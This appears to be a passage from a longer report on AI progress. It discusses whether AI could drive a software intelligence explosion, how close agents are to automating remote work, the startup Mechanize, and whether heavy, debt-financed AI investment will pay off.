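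If compute accounts for a share *c* of research effort and researchers for the rest, then with compute fixed, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1/(1 − *c*). *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a share of about two-thirds, which raises the threshold to 3. Only the doubtful SAT estimate is above that. If compute and researchers can replace each other less easily than this formula assumes, research effort eventually stops growing and progress slows whatever the value of r.

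Patel replied that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less compute, and cited a survey in which AI researchers expected to make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of the compute. That implies a share for compute of only about 0.32 and a threshold of about 1.5, close to the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Erdil doubted that we can learn much from such intuitions, because a researcher with few chips still benefits from discoveries by others who have more. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has a thirtieth of the compute.

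Patel's better reply is that improved algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the software level doubles and each experiment then needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of researchers, and the threshold returns to 1. This argument fails if only the largest experiments are informative. Some methods help only at the largest scale, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

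Besiroglu thought the estimates of r were ambiguous even if experiments did not matter, and called the data "not great". But if AI matched human abilities by 2027, he would put the probability of a software-only singularity "quite high", because reaching that level with so little compute would imply very fast software progress.

### Evidence since the episode

Algorithmic progress now looks faster than it did in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The 2024 study that Besiroglu co-wrote implied about 2.7-fold a year, for text prediction alone. Some of the difference comes from measuring a wider range of abilities. Both figures are rates of progress, and r also depends on how much research effort and experimental compute went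 into that progress.

OpenAI's pretraining losses show a sharper change. Its chief scientist released them in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times faster. As Kaplan notes, this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so reasoning training cannot directly explain the drop.

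However, larger runs, better data and better algorithms all lower the loss, and we cannot separate their effects using the trend alone. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum member gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. By this account, the company applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used chips it already had. The timing fits, and if gw is right, the jump is little evidence about whether AI is speeding up research.

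METR's 2026 investigation of research at Anthropic provides more direct evidence of AI's contribution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees a roughly twofold speed-up from added labour as evidence against the strictest versions of the compute objection, but still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

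Even the cause of Anthropic's speed-up is disputed. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that AI agents could not yet have helped much. Anthropic's doubling, in late 2025, might be a later result of the same advance. If so, a new method caused the speed-up, and the episode cannot show how much extra research labour adds to progress.

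Knowing AI's share of the research work would not give r either. Suppose AI instantly did a quarter of a company's research and the total amount of work stayed the same. Research would then go about a third faster. The gain could be greater if AI also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if people spent much of their time checking AI's work. If the company also added chips during that time, even an exact figure for the speed-up would combine the effects of more labour and more compute.

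A cleaner test would vary researchers and compute separately. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that some laboratories already have several pretraining teams with different numbers of people and chips, and asked them to publish the results. He expected even those results to settle little, because companies rarely give a team far more people without also giving it more chips, or the reverse.

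## AI agents, the automation of work, and whether the investment pays

Spending on more computing and better algorithms pays off only if customers pay for what the resulting models do. The largest potential market is work that people do now, so the case for the spending depends on how much of that work AI can take over, and when.

### From benchmarks to jobs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model reads the goal and proposes an action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software performs the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

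A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that can take over a computer-based job without anyone redesigning the job for it. On Epoch AI's podcast, Besiroglu gave the example of logging in to a computer remotely, finding a fault and fixing it. He also mentioned finance and accounting, and said people could do roughly half the work in the economy remotely.

Forecasts of automation often treat four different achievements as one.

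| Achievement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Solving a benchmark | Answering set questions that have known answers |
| Doing a task | Producing one usable piece of work from a clear brief |
| Doing a job | Choosing and combining tasks for months, and learning how one employer works |
| Automating all remote work | Doing every job that people could do at a computer |

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil used travel agents to explain the difference between a task and a job. Booking flights and hotels, the work people associate with travel agents, takes up a small part of their time, so software that books flights doesn't replace them. Patel objected that everything else people do on a computer is made up of similar small tasks. Erdil agreed that each task is simple, but said the difficulty is in putting them together.

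A simple calculation supports Erdil. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot fix its mistakes. It will complete a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step project almost never. An agent that notices and corrects its errors can do much better, so success on long projects depends heavily on error correction, which short benchmarks barely test.

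### Why coding and mathematics came first

Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts both work best where answers are easy to check. Software can grade a program or a formal proof in seconds, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts. Most office work can't be checked this way.

Besiroglu also noted that the hardest mathematics benchmarks of the time took people hours, while important tasks in the economy take weeks or months. He expected AI to need "slightly longer" to learn to carry out such long plans than to solve the benchmarks.

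Besiroglu and Erdil put most weight on Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy can be hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have moved about and handled objects for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for evolution to make them very good at it. Chess and algebra are too recent for that, so machines can overtake people at them more easily.

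In a conversation with Barnett, Erdil added that how much people vary in a skill can show whether evolution has refined it. Getting chess programs from the level of an average club player to world champion took about 100,000 times more computing and software progress. Evolution would be unlikely to leave such a wide gap in a skill that mattered for survival. By contrast, nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, which suggests that it will be hard for machines.

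Remote work doesn't require physical manipulation, so Besiroglu asked Erdil what would make it hard to automate. Erdil said the difficulty was learning from few examples. A new employee may be unproductive for months while learning how the employer works, but needs far less data than a model does. Models also failed to act on information they could provide. Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get through a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, but was stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game.

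The paradox is less useful for predicting when agents will manage long projects. Patel argued that other animals can't plan the way people do, so long-term planning is a recent skill that machines should acquire quickly. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that people differ mainly in having language and culture. Depending on who is right, the paradox implies either fast or slow progress.

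### The forecasts for remote work

On the Epoch AI podcast, Besiroglu said full automation by 2030 was "probably too soon". But he thought training a model with 10,000 times more compute than GPT-4 would bring AI much closer to being a drop-in remote worker.

Patel later asked when such a worker would arrive. Erdil said around 2045 for AI that can do literally everything people can do remotely. Besiroglu told Patel to shorten Erdil's forecasts by five years or 20%, which gives about 2040. He noted that the answer depends on whether the AI has to do everything or only most things, but gave no date for the weaker standard.

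These dates are rough. In the conversation with Barnett, also from 2025, Erdil gave about 30 years for the same achievement, down from 40 in November 2023. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Besiroglu and Erdil told the *New York Times* after Mechanize's launch that agents able to handle any computer-based job were 20 to 30 years away, while Barnett expected 10 to 20. Counting from 2025, Besiroglu's range is 2045 to 2055, later than what he told Patel.

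Besiroglu reasoned from the past decade, when AI gained a major new ability, such as fluent language, about once every three years. Each took roughly a thousandfold increase in training compute. He named three abilities that might still be missing: staying coherent over long periods, acting independently, and fully understanding images and sound. If new abilities kept arriving every three years, AI would have all three by about 2034. But if each required another thousandfold increase, the three together would take a billion times more compute, and Besiroglu thought the economy could supply only 1,000 to 10,000 times more. A date around 2040 therefore makes sense if new abilities depend mainly on compute and growth in compute slows.

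Patel doubted that the missing abilities would take so much compute, since turning a text predictor into a chatbot had taken only about 1% more, and training it to reason had also taken little. Besiroglu answered that these steps look simple only because of years of earlier work, and that nobody could have built a reasoning model in 2015. He allowed that agency might look just as simple in three to five years.

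Patel also cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every seven months. Starting from one hour in April 2025, that trend reaches about five months of full-time work by the end of 2030. Erdil objected that METR's tasks are compact and have clear measures of success, unlike most research and office work. If he is right, the trend shows how fast AI is improving at well-specified tasks but may be a poor guide to its progress on whole jobs.

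### Mechanize

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett founded Mechanize to supply the training they thought agents lacked. The company builds simulated workplaces with email, chat, browsers and code editors, where a model attempts tasks and receives a grade. In effect, it is trying to make office work as easy to grade as code. Besiroglu compared building the simulations to making "a very boring video game". AI laboratories use them to train models, which Mechanize doesn't do itself. The company started with software engineering, but its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work.

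Dyos reported six days after the launch that the goal of replacing human workers had drawn heavy criticism online. The founders had already defended the goal in their announcement, where Barnett and colleagues wrote that full automation could bring "vast abundance" and much higher standards of living.

Abundance from automation would not necessarily reach everyone. Erdil argued on the Epoch AI podcast that once machines can do every job, automation will no longer move people into better-paid work, as economists often say it does. If an AI uses as much power as a person and does ten times the work, an employer will pay the person no more than a tenth of what that power costs. He still expected humanity as a whole to be much richer, because people own land and capital that would soar in value. Anyone who owns neither would depend on the generosity of others or on the state. Besiroglu raised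 a nearer-term problem, that AI might automate jobs faster than people can retrain, which would widen inequality.

Google wanted the team for its work on AI coding. Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) that talks were under way over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee. Google had completed the deal by 12 September 2026, and Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

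### What agents could do by late 2026

Agents have improved fastest at well-specified tasks. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often a client would find their work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The next-best models in Anthropic's comparison scored about 21%. The index measures performance on tasks that start with a brief and end with a delivery, and the best agent still fails on more than half of them.

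In software, AI now writes most of the code. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that agents can also handle very large projects if the results are easy to check. For example, GitHub used agents to rebuild one of its programs as more than 800,000 lines of new code in three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes how one engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. A rewrite suits agents because engineers can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's.

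AI progressed faster in mathematics than Epoch AI's researchers expected. On the podcast, they said the group's median expectation was that AI would solve many research-level benchmark questions by 2030. In 2025 Erdil told Patel that no reasoning model had come up with a mathematical concept even slightly interesting to mathematicians. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The exponent determines how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, and mathematicians had been trying to find it for decades.

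The results are much weaker on work without a clear way to check it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks drawn from its own work and graded them by hand. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Even when a model scores 82%, an employer who has to find and fix the missing part may save little time. The models tended to stop at their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings, and rated their own output above human work that was better.

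Jobs have changed less than these scores might suggest. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is slightly more than one in a thousand workers over three and a half years, although the count excludes companies that hired fewer people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of change in organisations to matter more than AI's abilities. On the podcast, Sevilla gave the pandemic as a counterexample, when companies adapted to remote work very quickly because they had to.

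Besiroglu and his colleagues were therefore right that AI would do well on benchmarks long before it automated jobs, but they were too cautious about its progress in mathematics. Their forecasts for the automation of all remote work remain untested, because none of this evidence covers an agent working for months in one job. Besiroglu told Patel that he would change his mind if an AI could finish a newly released video game it had never seen, or more generally complete long projects in unfamiliar settings.

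### The wage bill as a market

The argument for investing in AI starts with how much the world spends on wages. On the podcast, Sevilla put this at about $70 trillion a year, while Epoch AI's scaling report and Mechanize's announcement both use $60 trillion. One percent of that would be $600–700 billion a year. Besiroglu stressed that wages are paid every year, so capturing even a fraction of them would justify investing hundreds of billions of dollars or more. He thought investment at the time was much too low.

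But replacing $600 billion of wages does not bring in $600 billion of revenue, because customers switch to AI partly to save money. GitHub's rewrite cost about $120,000 in AI fees, and its lead engineer estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that means ten people at $200,000 a year each, the work would have cost $2–4 million, and the AI supplier received 3–6% of that. At that rate, AI would have to do work worth 17–33% of all wages to earn $600 billion. The wage bill is therefore a poor estimate of AI revenue, which could also exceed it, because lower prices create demand. GitHub, for example, might never have paid a team to do the rewrite.

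Competition keeps prices down. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so neither company can easily charge far more than the other. Full automation would push sellers' prices down further. Besiroglu noted that an H100 chip costs about $30,000 and may do as much computation as a human brain. If its work brought in an ordinary American wage, the income would cover the cost of another chip within about a year. But if the number of AI workers doubled every year, the price of their work would fall, as Erdil's argument about human wages implies. Erdil expected the gains to go increasingly to the owners of things hard to multiply, such as land and energy.

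For now, chips are scarce, and Nvidia makes most of the profit. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, spending about $2.10 for every dollar it received, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

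### Building before the demand arrives

Besiroglu argued that companies should build well before AI can automate much work, because power plants and chip factories take years to build. Otherwise, if a very capable model arrived suddenly, the capacity to run it would not exist. This is a good reason to start early on power plants and factories, which last for decades, but a weaker reason to buy chips early, because companies can order them much later. New chips get 44% faster every year, so a chip that sits idle for three years is about a third as fast as a new one.

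Timing matters even more when the money is borrowed. Suppose a company borrows $300 billion at 8% interest to build a cluster for a 2e29 FLOP run, and the chips are worthless after five years. The table shows how much it must earn each year before then, beyond what it spends on electricity and staff, to repay the loan.

| Start of revenue | Needed per year |
|---|---|
| Immediately | $75 billion |
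| After one year | $98 billion |
| After two years | $136 billion |

Even a correct forecast of AI's eventual value can ruin a borrower if the revenue comes two years late.

Epoch AI's scaling report names signs that could convince companies to invest this much. One was a model like GPT-5 bringing in over $20 billion in its first year, and another was AI that could operate a browser and work independently in the background. Agents now do this work, and OpenAI's annual revenue is running at more than twice that $20 billion, though it covers all the company's products. In 2023, Erdil expected a leading laboratory to need about ten years to reach $30–100 billion a year in revenue. Three years later, OpenAI was at about $50 billion.

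That growth may have stalled. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly the same at the end of November 2026 as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Besiroglu told Patel that he saw perhaps a 40% chance of OpenAI reaching $100 billion in revenue, and that it would take a figure more like $500 billion to change his views much. Revenue of $500 billion would be ten times the current figure but less than 1% of the world's wages.

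The industry is borrowing heavily. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a customer that spends the money on its chips, so trouble at one company can quickly spread to others. The Bank also warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. Chip stocks had already lost a quarter of their value in October and November. If lenders pull back, developers will have to pay for their next clusters out of revenue, and OpenAI's revenue does not yet cover its current costs.
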